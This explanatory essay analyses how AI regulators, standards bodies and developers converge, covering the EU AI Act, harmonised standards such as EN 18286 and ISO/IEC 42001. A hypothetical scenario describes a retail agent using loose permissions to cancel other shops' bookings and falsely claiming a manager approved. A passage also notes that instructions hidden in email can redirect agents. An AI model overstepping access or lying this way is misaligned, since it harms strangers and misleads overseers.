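# Institutional isomorphism in AI oversight: how regulators, institutes and developers converge on common frameworks

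## What is institutional isomorphism, and who oversees AI?

Institutional isomorphism is the process by which organizations in the same field come to resemble each other for reasons other than efficiency. Sociologists developed the idea in the late 1970s and early 1980s, often by studying schools, firms and public agencies, which had adopted much the same departments, job titles and procedures even where these did little to help the work. They took the word "isomorphism" from mathematics, where it means sameness of structure.

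AI oversight has grown fast enough for the idea to be useful there too. An overseer is any public or private body that sets, checks or enforces safety requirements for AI. Lawmakers, standards committees, government testing institutes, auditors and the companies that build the most capable systems now use overlapping lists of risks, similar thresholds for extra caution and many of the same tests. Agreement on a test is good news if overseers chose it because it is the best available, but it is weak evidence that the test works if they adopted it because a more powerful body asked for it or because nobody knew what else to do.

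### Why organizations in a field look alike

In their 1983 article "The Iron Cage Revisited", Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell posed the classic question of why organizations are so similar. The forum post *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices* quotes their answer, which names three mechanisms. Powell's interest came partly from watching students. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, he recalls brightly dressed young people running into the bathrooms before job interviews and coming out in muted business clothes, convinced that nobody would take them seriously otherwise.

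The "iron cage" is Max Weber's image for bureaucracy's hold on modern life. Weber attributed the spread of bureaucracy largely to market competition, which favors the most efficient organizations. Jens Beckert notes in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010) that DiMaggio and Powell deliberately left competition out because they wanted an alternative to that account.

An organizational field is a set of organizations that share an understanding of their business and deal with one another more often, and with more at stake, than with outsiders. A field includes more than competitors. For example, universities, the ministry that funds them, the agencies that accredit them and the associations their staff belong to are all in the same field.

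Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by those that an organization depends on. The state is the usual source, but a large customer can also apply this pressure. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) mentions firms that must be certified under a standard from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, before a buyer will accept them as suppliers. A small maker of machine parts that needs this certificate ends up with the same sort of manual, internal audits and record-keeping as every other supplier, whether or not its parts needed improving.

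Mimetic isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty. When nobody can tell in advance which arrangement will work, copying a well-regarded peer takes little effort and gives officials a defense if the policy fails, because they can say others would have done the same. Beckert gives the example of "zero tolerance" policing, which other American cities adopted after New York did in the 1990s, although nobody could establish that it had reduced crime.

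Normative isomorphism works through shared professional training and norms. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, describe how personnel departments appeared in organizations of all sorts after psychology produced a theory of personnel selection and certified specialists in it. People who learned the same methods at the same schools bring them to whichever employer hires them, so the methods can spread without anyone ordering it and without the people involved feeling uncertain.

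Real cases tend to mix the channels. Beckert retells the history of German antitrust law, which Sigrid Quack and Marie-Laure Djelic had studied. Until 1945 cartels organized much of German industry. The American occupation authorities wanted antitrust rules and found allies in the Freiburg School, a marginal group of economists who already opposed cartels. The authorities sponsored training and visits to the United States for these economists, then brought them in to help draft the law, which passed in 1957. A professional community grew up around the law and, after the occupiers had lost their influence, pressed for similar rules at the European level.

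### Legitimacy and decoupling

An organization that conforms gains legitimacy, a general belief that it is a proper body of its kind and deserves to go on operating. Meyer and Rowan argued, six years before DiMaggio and Powell, that legitimacy benefits an organization independently of its results. An organization with the expected offices and policies can point to them when someone questions its conduct, and lenders, donors and governments support it more readily, while one without them looks negligent. Companies commission econometric analyses that reassure investors "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". Building owners put up No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforces the rule, because a missing sign invites a charge of negligence and, in the extreme case, closure by the state.

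Such structures can get in the way of the work, and the expectations behind them can conflict. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations cope by decoupling, which means adopting a structure or policy on paper without changing actual practice, as when a no-smoking sign goes up but people keep smoking. This lasts only as long as outsiders trust the organization to do what it professes, so an organization that decouples has reason to avoid close inspection or at least, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson put it, to control the process.

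Meyer and Rowan placed organizations along a line according to how easily outsiders can judge their output. Producers with a clear technology and a product that buyers can evaluate are near one end, and schools, research units and government bureaucracies are near the other. A customer or a government agency can inspect a car and condemn it, but discrediting a high-school graduate is much harder. AI oversight probably belongs near the schools, because much of its purpose is to prevent disasters, and years may pass before anyone can tell an effective procedure from an empty one. On Meyer and Rowan's account, such a field should show strong conformity and a good deal of paper compliance.

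They also saw that organizations influence their surroundings, and that powerful ones try to build their own goals and procedures into the rules. Car makers, in their example, try to shape public opinion about what makes a car desirable, the legal standard for a satisfactory car, and the rules courts use to decide whether a manufacturer is liable. Rivals must then compete under rules that the incumbents helped to write. So when a regulator and the companies it oversees think in the same categories, those categories may have come from the companies.

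### Other reasons for looking alike

Organizations can also grow alike for reasons unrelated to legitimacy. Competition may eliminate those that do things badly. Organizations may each study the evidence and reach the same conclusion, or they may all face a problem that has only one sensible solution. Political scientists who study why policies spread across countries consider similar explanations. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) contrasts norms that experts and international organizations define, coercion by powerful states and lenders, competition for investment and exports, and learning.

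If competition drives convergence, bodies that don't adopt a common framework should lose something measurable, such as customers or investment. Organizations should also be most alike where they sell nearly the same thing and compete on cost, which is the condition Beckert gives for competition to make them alike. Regulators seldom go out of business, so the competition that matters for them is over companies that can relocate. A sign of it would be one government loosening its rules soon after its neighbors did.

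A body that learns from others would wait for results, copy practices that had worked, adapt them to its own circumstances and drop them if the evidence turned against them. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report a study by Still and Strang of how an elite bank benchmarked itself against leading firms. The bank chose to imitate prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. One would expect this pattern from imitation and professional ties, though prestigious firms may be prestigious because they do things well. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, drawing together a volume of studies on the spread of policies, doubted that governments learn in the way economics textbooks describe, because doing so requires too much information and inference. They found strong support for competition as an explanation, especially where investors can see how a policy affects their returns, as with taxation,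 and strong support for emulation as well. They noted that cause and effect are not always clear even for a policy like privatization.

Bodies may converge because they face the same problem, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. If it is right, each body should adopt the solution when it faces the problem, and bodies without the problem should not adopt it. Copied features that do not fit the adopter's situation are therefore evidence of isomorphism. A clear case would be a country that sets up an office to license developers of advanced AI, though it hosts none and expects none.

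Schneiberg and Clemens, in *The Typical Tools for the Job* (2006), review how sociologists have looked for this sort of misfit among nations. In the simplest design, researchers look for policies that spread regardless of a country's economy or politics. Until the Second World War, countries adopted international standards for reporting educational data at a rate of 10 to 15 percent per decade. Then the rate jumped, and researchers soon had no countries left to study that had not adopted them. In another design, researchers measure each country's international ties. Countries that held more memberships in international environmental organizations were more likely to pass environmental impact laws and create national parks.

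Findings like these show that something outside the country had an influence, but they reveal much less about what it was. Membership in an international body may bring a threat, useful evidence, or an idea of how a respectable state behaves, and Schneiberg and Clemens complain that researchers have too often assumed the last of these.

AI makes the problem worse because its overseers do face a common challenge. The same few companies sell the same models across much of the world, which is enough to explain why overseers in different countries examine the same models. It would explain less well why countries with different economies and enemies settled on an identical list of dangers.

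Despite the theory's fame, Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that most empirical researchers assume organizations in a field grow alike, and only a few test whether they do. DiMaggio and Powell did not say clearly in what respect organizations become similar, so the findings vary with what is measured. American schools resembled each other more at the higher levels of administration than at the lower levels, closer to teaching. The programs that American colleges offered grew less alike as the field matured. Rachel Ashworth and colleagues found that British public organizations largely complied with institutional pressure but converged much less on a common practice. Researchers studying whether AI overseers are growing alike therefore need to specify which features they are comparing.

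### Pressures that also drive organizations apart

Beckert makes the more basic objection that research in this tradition has focused so consistently on similarity that it neglects divergence, and that every mechanism in the theory can produce either. He does not blame DiMaggio and Powell, who set out to explain similarity and never claimed it was the more important outcome.

The pressures that make institutions alike can also keep them different. Colonial powers had enough force to reproduce their own institutions abroad, but they chose to give their subjects different ones, with fewer political rights. Professional training can also lead to different institutions when the professionals come from separate traditions. Frank Dobbin's study of nineteenth-century railways found that France, Britain and the United States began from very similar conditions but ended with distinct railway policies,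 because policymakers in each country followed its own style of regulation. Imitation can fail when a model looks foreign. In the early twentieth century, German lawmakers rejected a British-style estate tax as culturally alien, without basing their case on its fiscal or economic effects. Competition can also lead to difference, since competitors often do best in a niche that no rival occupies.

Beckert suggests that institutions are likely to converge where a strong outside power pushes for it, where professionals in different countries share the same ways of thinking, and where the people affected accept the model as legitimate. They are likely to diverge where the existing arrangement has powerful defenders, where a borrowed institution would fit badly with those around it, or where those in power prefer to be different. He concedes that these conditions are still vague. A bigger difficulty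 for AI is that both sets seem to hold at once. The specialists form a small international community and read much the same papers, while the governments they advise are often rivals with different legal traditions. We therefore need evidence, not just the theory, to determine how far oversight regimes have converged.

### The overseers of AI

Much of the argument about AI safety concerns frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so the label moves on as the technology does. Several kinds of body oversee these models:

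- Legislatures and regulators, which make binding rules and can punish breaches. The European Union's AI Act is a leading example, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises its rules for general-purpose models.
- Standards bodies, which write technical documents on how to do a job properly. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish AI standards together for use worldwide. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organizations, write the ones meant to support EU law.
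- AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, whatever their current names. Britain founded its institute in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute.
- Private evaluators and auditors. Some, like the American non-profit METR, test what models can do. Others check whether a company follows a standard or its own stated policy.
- Developers, which oversee themselves through frontier safety frameworks.

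A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one. Most such frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. For instance, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model could give a person with little training serious help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model has reached that point, the developer must strengthen its protections before release.

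These bodies fit the definition of an organizational field reasonably well. An institute tests a developer's model, a regulator reads the developer's framework, and an auditor checks the company against a standard that its own staff may have helped to draft. Their organizational structures have little in common. The similarities that matter for safety are in which dangers they list, what level of ability triggers a safeguard, and which tests they accept as evidence.

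Agreement on those things has real advantages. A developer that faces one set of tests instead of six can do them thoroughly, and results from different countries become comparable. A new institute that borrows a working method also avoids some trial and error, an advantage that Beckert counts among the attractions of imitation. The worry is that a danger missing from the common list could become a blind spot, one that no overseer looks for. If every overseer drew its list from the same few sources, a tenth overseer would search the same places as the other nine. Does convergence leave all of them blind to the same unexpected danger, or do enough differences remain for one of them to notice it?

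## Which older kinds of regulation did AI oversight copy?

AI oversight took many of its procedures from three older fields: product safety, data protection, and the management standards that companies follow for quality and information security. Each field's procedures suit a particular kind of object, and they often do not fit general-purpose models. They fit even less well with AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using outside tools such as email or payment systems, with little human involvement.

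### Product safety

The European Union regulates toys, boats, lifts and many other goods under a common approach called the New Legislative Framework. A law sets essential requirements in general terms, for instance that a toy must not choke a small child. The manufacturer usually meets them by following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that supports the law. It then carries out a conformity assessment to check that the product meets the requirements. For some riskier products, an outside body must do this check. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark and may sell the product anywhere in the EU, while national authorities monitor the market and can order unsafe goods off it.

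The AI Act applies this sequence to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Its provider, normally the company that developed it, must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and assess conformity before sale. The provider may then accept any remaining risk it judges acceptable, an approach that Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

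*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that EU lawmakers extended the product safety model from health and safety to fundamental rights. They also put duties on deployers, the organizations that use an AI system, which is unusual in product safety law.

Product safety regulation works best when the maker knows what the product is for and the product does not change after leaving the factory. A toy maker can test for loose parts because it knows that children put toys in their mouths. The Commission's 2021 proposal assumed that AI systems also had a narrow set of tasks. According to *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (Almada, 2025), the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the mistake obvious, and the dispute over how to fix it almost derailed the law. France and Germany were reluctant to burden local start-ups. The compromise created separate duties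 for general-purpose models, mainly documentation, with testing and incident reporting for the most capable ones.

That compromise covers the model, but an agent built on the model is a system, so its intended purpose matters again. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that an agent that screens CVs falls under the full high-risk rules, while one of the same design that summarizes meeting notes has only transparency duties. They advise the maker of a general-purpose agent either to exclude high-risk uses, by contract and by technical means, or to build for the strictest rules it can foresee. Under the interpretation in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), any use that the maker has not consistently ruled out counts as intended, so an employer who used a general assistant to filter job applications could turn the assistant's developer into the provider of a high-risk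 system.

Agents also change after sale. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act depends on systems having clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks and an obvious division of responsibility among the people involved. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Those requirements should keep such agents off the market, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents are not in that class.

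### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It requires organizations to assess the impact before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organization describes the processing and its purpose, judges whether the processing is necessary, and sets out the risks and its plans to reduce them.

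Article 27 of the AI Act requires a similar assessment, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), before first use the deployer records the system's purpose and scope, the people it affects, the specific risks, the oversight measures and what will happen if the risks materialize. Nannini and colleagues note that under Article 27(4) the GDPR assessment feeds into the new one.

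In 2018, Dillon Reisman and colleagues proposed an "algorithmic impact assessment", which was related to the GDPR's data protection impact assessment and modeled on environmental assessment.

The AI Act copied the GDPR's impact assessment duty in a narrower form. Any organization may have to do a GDPR assessment if its processing is risky enough, but Article 27 of the AI Act covers only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that score people for credit or for life and health insurance.

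Data protection starts from an identifiable person whose data an organization processes for a stated purpose. A hospital that buys software to rank patients can say who they are and what it will do with their records. *Position* (2026) argues that data protection governs access to identifiable information and its processing and storage, while AI governance must also deal with how a model behaves. A general-purpose model can help someone design a weapon without using any data about the eventual victims, so asking whose data the developer processed would not reveal the danger.

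The rights assessment is broader because it covers the people a system affects, not just those whose data it uses. It still needs a deployer who can identify those people in advance. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) reports growing agreement that impact assessments should examine specific uses. This makes sense for a hospital, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no single use to examine.

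Agents cause problems even where the data are clearly personal. Gardhouse and colleagues point to agents that work across private and professional life. For example, an assistant that a user has allowed to read their whole mailbox and arrange meetings might tell a colleague that a meeting has to move because of a hospital appointment.

### Quality and security management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to control its AI work. It does not set performance requirements for particular AI systems. The standard descends from ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and shares their structure. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the standard's own text, uses a structure with "identical clause numbers, clause titles, text and common terms" across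 management standards. The clauses run from the organization's context through leadership, planning, support and operation to evaluation and improvement. An organization sets goals and controls, applies them, audits itself, corrects the problems it finds and repeats the process.

The parts specific to AI are an impact assessment, borrowed from the second template, and a set of annexes. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives, plus a catalog of risk sources such as model drift. Accredited certifiers can check whether an organization meets the standard. Dhiman stresses that the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from outside the standard, from context, contract or law.

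Nannini and colleagues criticize ISO/IEC 42001 more strongly, arguing that it manages risk to the organization, whereas the AI Act addresses risk to people outside it. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the standard's impact assessment also covers consequences for individuals and societies. Still, European standards writers found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet all of the Act's quality-management requirements, and they drafted a separate standard. In October 2026, a quality-management standard became the first harmonised standard for the Act to appear.

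Information security also supplied the methods for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the file can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Developers therefore guard weights much as they would trade secrets, by limiting access, encrypting files and logging who opens them. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) describes a similar extension, which adds modules for AI governance, data, models and platforms to a security catalog that already covers backups and cloud services.

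These methods are designed for an asset whose owner wants to keep others away from it. They suit secret weights, but not weights a developer has published, because nobody can recall the copies. An agent also fits less well, because it is an asset that acts as a user, with its own logins for customer records, email and payments. An attacker does not need to steal an agent if a malicious instruction hidden in an incoming email can redirect it.

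Security staff have a good partial answer to this, which is to give the agent only the access its task requires. Nannini and colleagues insist on enforcing that limit in the software that connects the agent to its tools, because the model may ignore a written instruction such as "do not delete files." But a survey they cite found that current defenses do not stop an agent from doing harm with permissions it legitimately holds.

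### One agent, three templates

Suppose a furniture retailer deploys a customer-service agent built on another company's general-purpose model. The agent answers questions, looks up orders, issues refunds, sends emails and books deliveries in a courier's system. A customer complains that a sofa is late, but the courier has no free slots. The agent discovers that the courier set its permissions too loosely, so the retailer's account can cancel anybody's booking. It cancels twenty bookings made by other shops, takes a slot for the sofa, and tells the courier's depot that a manager approved the change. Nobody at the retailer foresaw any of this.

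Real agents have behaved almost as oddly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An improved version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Those losses fell mostly on the shop, so the courier example goes beyond this evidence.

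The product-safety rules would cover very little of this. Customer service is not on the high-risk list, so the retailer's main duty under the Act is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. That duty would apply to the missing label on the message to the depot, but not to the lie in it. The model's developer must supply documentation, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that such information is generic and does not address the risks of a particular deployment. If the agent also decided which customers could buy on credit, the high-risk rules would apply and require a risk assessment, which might mention the booking system.

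Under data protection rules, the customers' names, addresses and chat histories would raise an issue, and the retailer would probably restrict which records the agent can open. It would also be an issue if the agent read the names on the other shops' bookings, but not if it saw only twenty numbered slots. The retailer would not have to do a fundamental rights assessment, because it is a private firm that does no credit or insurance scoring.

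The management standards offer the best chance of prevention. A security officer working to ISO/IEC 27001 would probably ask which accounts the agent holds and try to remove the rights it does not need. But the faulty permission is in the courier's system, which is not on the retailer's list of assets, and the courier's security team sees a valid login from a business partner. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 would check that the retailer had assessed the agent's impact, but the assessment would cover the other shops only if somebody had thought of them. The problem is worse if the courier uses its own agent to handle cancellations. Nannini and colleagues say that ISO's companion guidance on impact assessment has no method for following effects through a chain of agents.

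So none of the three would flag the event as a whole, in which a system outside the high-risk class used valid access to harm strangers. Each procedure starts with a list of uses, data or assets drawn up in advance, and the cancellations were on none of those lists. Nannini and colleagues propose a better list, an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, connected systems, data flows and affected people. That would probably have worked for this retailer, since an engineer who wrote down "can cancel bookings" might well have asked whose bookings the agent could cancel. Such an inventory is much harder to make for a general assistant with a web browser, which can act on almost any site.

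### The case for borrowing

By borrowing from older regulation, AI oversight gained procedures that people had already tried and institutions to run them. Almada notes that bodies with decades of experience in product safety can enforce the AI Act, and the Commission's existing guide to product rules already explains terms such as "placing on the market". Staff also need less retraining. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* says that privacy professionals will find ISO/IEC 42001 familiar if they have worked with the related security and privacy standards. A firm that already runs audits for those standards can add AI to them rather than start a separate program.

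Copying older regulation saved less time than it might seem. A ready-made structure let the Commission propose a detailed law in April 2021, but standards bodies still had to write the technical content specific to AI, and they missed their deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the missing standards as one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. Those rules will now apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

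Defenders can also argue that the borrowed framework is flexible. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", so it already covers agents, and Nannini and colleagues think providers can solve many of the problems with careful engineering. Gardhouse and colleagues, however, expect rules built around individual models or systems to miss risks that arise only in use. Much depends on how well anyone can predict an agent's actions before deploying it, which is easier for a refund agent than for a general assistant.

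### Path dependence or isomorphism?

Several scholars explain the borrowing as path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later ones easier than others. Almada traces the AI Act to "institutional path dependencies". Member states gave the EU powers that largely concern the single market, so its AI law took the form of market regulation, although the Commission's own expert group had recommended an approach based on principles and rights. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) use path dependence to help explain the Act's design problems, and warn that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if lawmakers overlook how differently the two traditions work. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) also describe AI governance as path-dependent, with each jurisdiction following its own institutional habits. Malik and Solaiman (2025),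 in *Appraising the Institutional Framework of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*, see a risk that the Act will inherit the limits of the structures it reuses.

The Commission mostly copied its own earlier product law, which is path dependence rather than isomorphism, since isomorphism means copying other organizations. A wish for legitimacy may have contributed, as Almada lists the international reputation of EU product law among the advantages of using it as a model. ISO/IEC 42001 is a simpler case because ISO prescribes a shared structure for its management standards, so the committee had little occasion to ask whether that structure suited AI.

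The template the Commission chose in 2021 fits general-purpose models and agents poorly, but this is only weak evidence of isomorphism, because most AI products did have a narrow purpose then and the misfit became obvious only later. The 2026 amendments are stronger evidence, because agents were in wide use by then. Lawmakers moved deadlines, added prohibitions and reduced overlap with other product laws, yet they kept intended purpose as the basis for deciding which systems are high-risk. Firms and authorities had already spent years preparing for those categories, which would make them hard to replace even if nobody still thought they were the best available.

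## How do EU standards steer developers toward the same safeguards?

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. For example, a system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act gives no figure. Harmonised standards supply the detail, as they do in EU product law generally. These standards are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow them because of the presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that whoever follows a harmonised standard meets the matching requirements.

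### From request to presumption

The process starts with a standardization request, in which the European Commission tells the European standards bodies which legal requirements to cover. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the AI Act, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management.

CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in JTC 21, a joint technical committee on AI founded in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards body, such as DIN in Germany. European Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. In a written reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said seven officials were registered with the committee, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The officials explain the law and point out where a draft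 departs from it, but do not write the text. Once a draft is ready, anyone may comment on it through the national bodies. Those bodies then vote on it, and CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard.

A newly published standard carries the presumption only once it passes a Commission assessment and is listed in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC to check, for instance, that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that other people could reproduce the tests. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, which an annex maps to its clauses. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, in which case the Commission may restrict or withdraw the listing.

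A provider would normally have to show that its system meets the law. The presumption of conformity shifts that burden to public authorities, which must show that the system does not comply.

### Why companies follow a voluntary standard

The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* says that providers may ignore harmonised standards and interpret the Act for themselves, with the help of guides or legal opinions. This is harder than following a standard. Suppose two companies sell credit-scoring software, which the Act treats as high-risk. One adopts the listed standard on quality management and keeps the records it requires, so an inspector who doubts its arrangements has to find a specific failing. The other designs its own arrangements, which may be better, but it must interpret each paragraph of the Act's article on quality management, document how its methods comply, and hope that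 the inspector reads the law the same way. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, calls the listed standards "the safest path" and warns that companies without one need more rigorous documentation.

Many companies that use their own method would probably switch to the standard, even if they thought their method was safer. This is a mild form of coercive isomorphism, because companies depend on the EU for access to its market and the EU has made one way of complying much cheaper than the rest. Since the standard's advantage is that it makes compliance cheaper to prove, wide adoption would be poor evidence that it prevents harm. The standard would still give small firms without legal departments instructions they can follow, and let inspectors compare companies that keep the same kinds of records.

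The standards bodies also face some pressure, because Article 41 of the Act lets the European Commission write "common specifications" if they do not deliver adequate standards. This pressure is not very strong at present. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications and might instead issue guidance to cover the delay. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

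### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and they were due in April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, partly because of the quality of the drafts. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards related to one another, and what each should cover.

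The first standard approved was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. The Commission listed it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. EN 18286 can therefore give the presumption of conformity, but only for the duty to run a quality management system. The European Parliament reported that the other requested standards were still under development in October.

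So far, EU standards push developers toward similar management routines and much less toward the same safeguards, partly because the quality management standard, EN 18286, has come first. It covers a company's procedures, such as who approves a release and who handles complaints, so two companies could both follow it and give their products quite different protections. The standards on accuracy, robustness and human oversight should have more effect on the products themselves, but they are unfinished. EN 18286 also fits awkwardly with the Commission's own checklist, under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company. The checklist serves EU product law in general, and this is another place where that template does not quite suit AI.

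Meanwhile, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses were due to apply. Those rules now start in December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

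In the regulation's second recital, the European Union (2026) attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their supervisory arrangements. The recital is still good evidence that the standards are voluntary mainly in form, because a late standard would be a poor reason to postpone a law if companies could easily comply without it. The postponement also means that companies that dislike the rules can benefit from a slow standards committee, although the delay doesn't prove that anyone caused it on purpose.

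In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, better standards would not solve the problem.

### General-purpose models

Frontier developers' models fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI. The European Parliament found that by October 2026 the European Commission had not yet requested standards for these models. The Commission instead points developers to the GPAI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies, academics and civil society. It describes the Code as one voluntary way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The chapters on transparency and copyright address all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is for those with the most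 capable ones.

The Commission compares the Code to harmonised standards, and following the Code is a recognized way for developers to show compliance. But unlike following a harmonised standard, it does not give the presumption of conformity, so developers still have to demonstrate that they comply.

The pressure to conform may still be nearly as strong. Under Article 53 of the Act, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. The Commission has endorsed the Code, and its AI Office supervises the models. A developer that signs can therefore expect its supervisor to accept its general approach. One that refuses has to persuade the same office that its own approach is as good. Frontier developers face only this one supervisor for these rules, whereas credit-scoring firms face many national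 authorities, which might disagree.

The Commission could still choose to adopt the Code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would give it "general validity" across the EU. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, after a complaint about the Commission's handling of this choice and about possible discrepancies between the Code and the Commission's guidelines on the Act.

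### International standards in Europe, and European standards abroad

European standards bodies prefer to build on international work where they can. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, a European standard may refer to an ISO standard or adopt it whole. JTC 21 adopts some international texts and writes other standards itself. Smith illustrates this in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* by comparing two drafts. The logging draft, ISO/IEC 24970, came from the international committee and was going through the European procedure under its ISO/IEC number, while the quality management draft, EN 18286, was "home-grown".

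For quality management, JTC 21 could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had compared that standard with Article 17 of the Act, found "foundational differences" in what counts as a risk and in the purpose of the management system, and ruled it unsuitable.

The Commission checked whether the existing management standard fit and accepted a delay and more drafting work, which counts against the idea that AI overseers simply copy whatever is prestigious and close at hand. As a result, companies that sell worldwide may now need to satisfy two overlapping management standards. Logging standards were probably easier to share because engineers in different countries can agree on how to record an event without agreeing on whose safety comes first.

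EU concepts may also spread internationally through experts who work on more than one standards committee. The European Commission says that StandICT.eu, an EU-backed program, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European specialists so that they can take leading roles in international standards bodies. The Commission also trains and funds experts to align their contributions with EU priorities.

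The Commission also makes a larger claim, that harmonised standards will "position the EU to set global benchmarks for trustworthy AI". The best evidence for it so far comes from Britain, where *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the national standards body BSI, offers the standard as a British one. But BSI remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit, and the front page of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), says that members must follow the two organisations' rules when they turn a European standard into a national one. The British edition is therefore a consequence of membership and did not require the British government to decide that the EU's approach was right.

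The British edition of EN 18286 gives British companies no new legal duties at home. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) presents the standard as support for meeting Article 17 of the EU Act, which matters to firms that sell in the EU. Those firms may well change how they work, which would be real influence on companies abroad. Stronger evidence of such influence would be a government outside the European system citing EN 18286 in its own law, or a company applying it to products it never sells in Europe. It is too early to expect either, because the duties the standard supports do not apply until December 2027. The standard's full title ends with "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes", which will not help its adoption abroad. ISO/IEC 42001 seems more likely to become a worldwide benchmark.

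### Who decides, and who can watch

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission supervises this work. The group objected that private organizations were writing rules with legal effect, that a few large companies dominated the writing, and that the public could not observe the process.

To illustrate the first objection, suppose a standard on data quality told the makers of credit-scoring software how to test for discrimination against women. One test might compare the shares of men and women the software approves. Another might compare how often it rejects men and women who would have repaid. The same software can pass one test and fail the other. The choice of test therefore partly settles what equal treatment means for someone who wants a loan, though an engineer may see it as a technical detail.

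The Commission replied that drafting is "a private, independently operating activity", in which it may not dictate technical content as long as the result meets the law. It argued that control comes from its request, its monitoring, its final assessment, and the right of Parliament and member states to object. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, cited the Commission's close supervision of the drafting as one reason why harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission does sometimes reject a text, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. But these checks work better for spotting a missing requirement than for reopening a choice between two defensible tests, because both tests might look adequate to an official working from a checklist.

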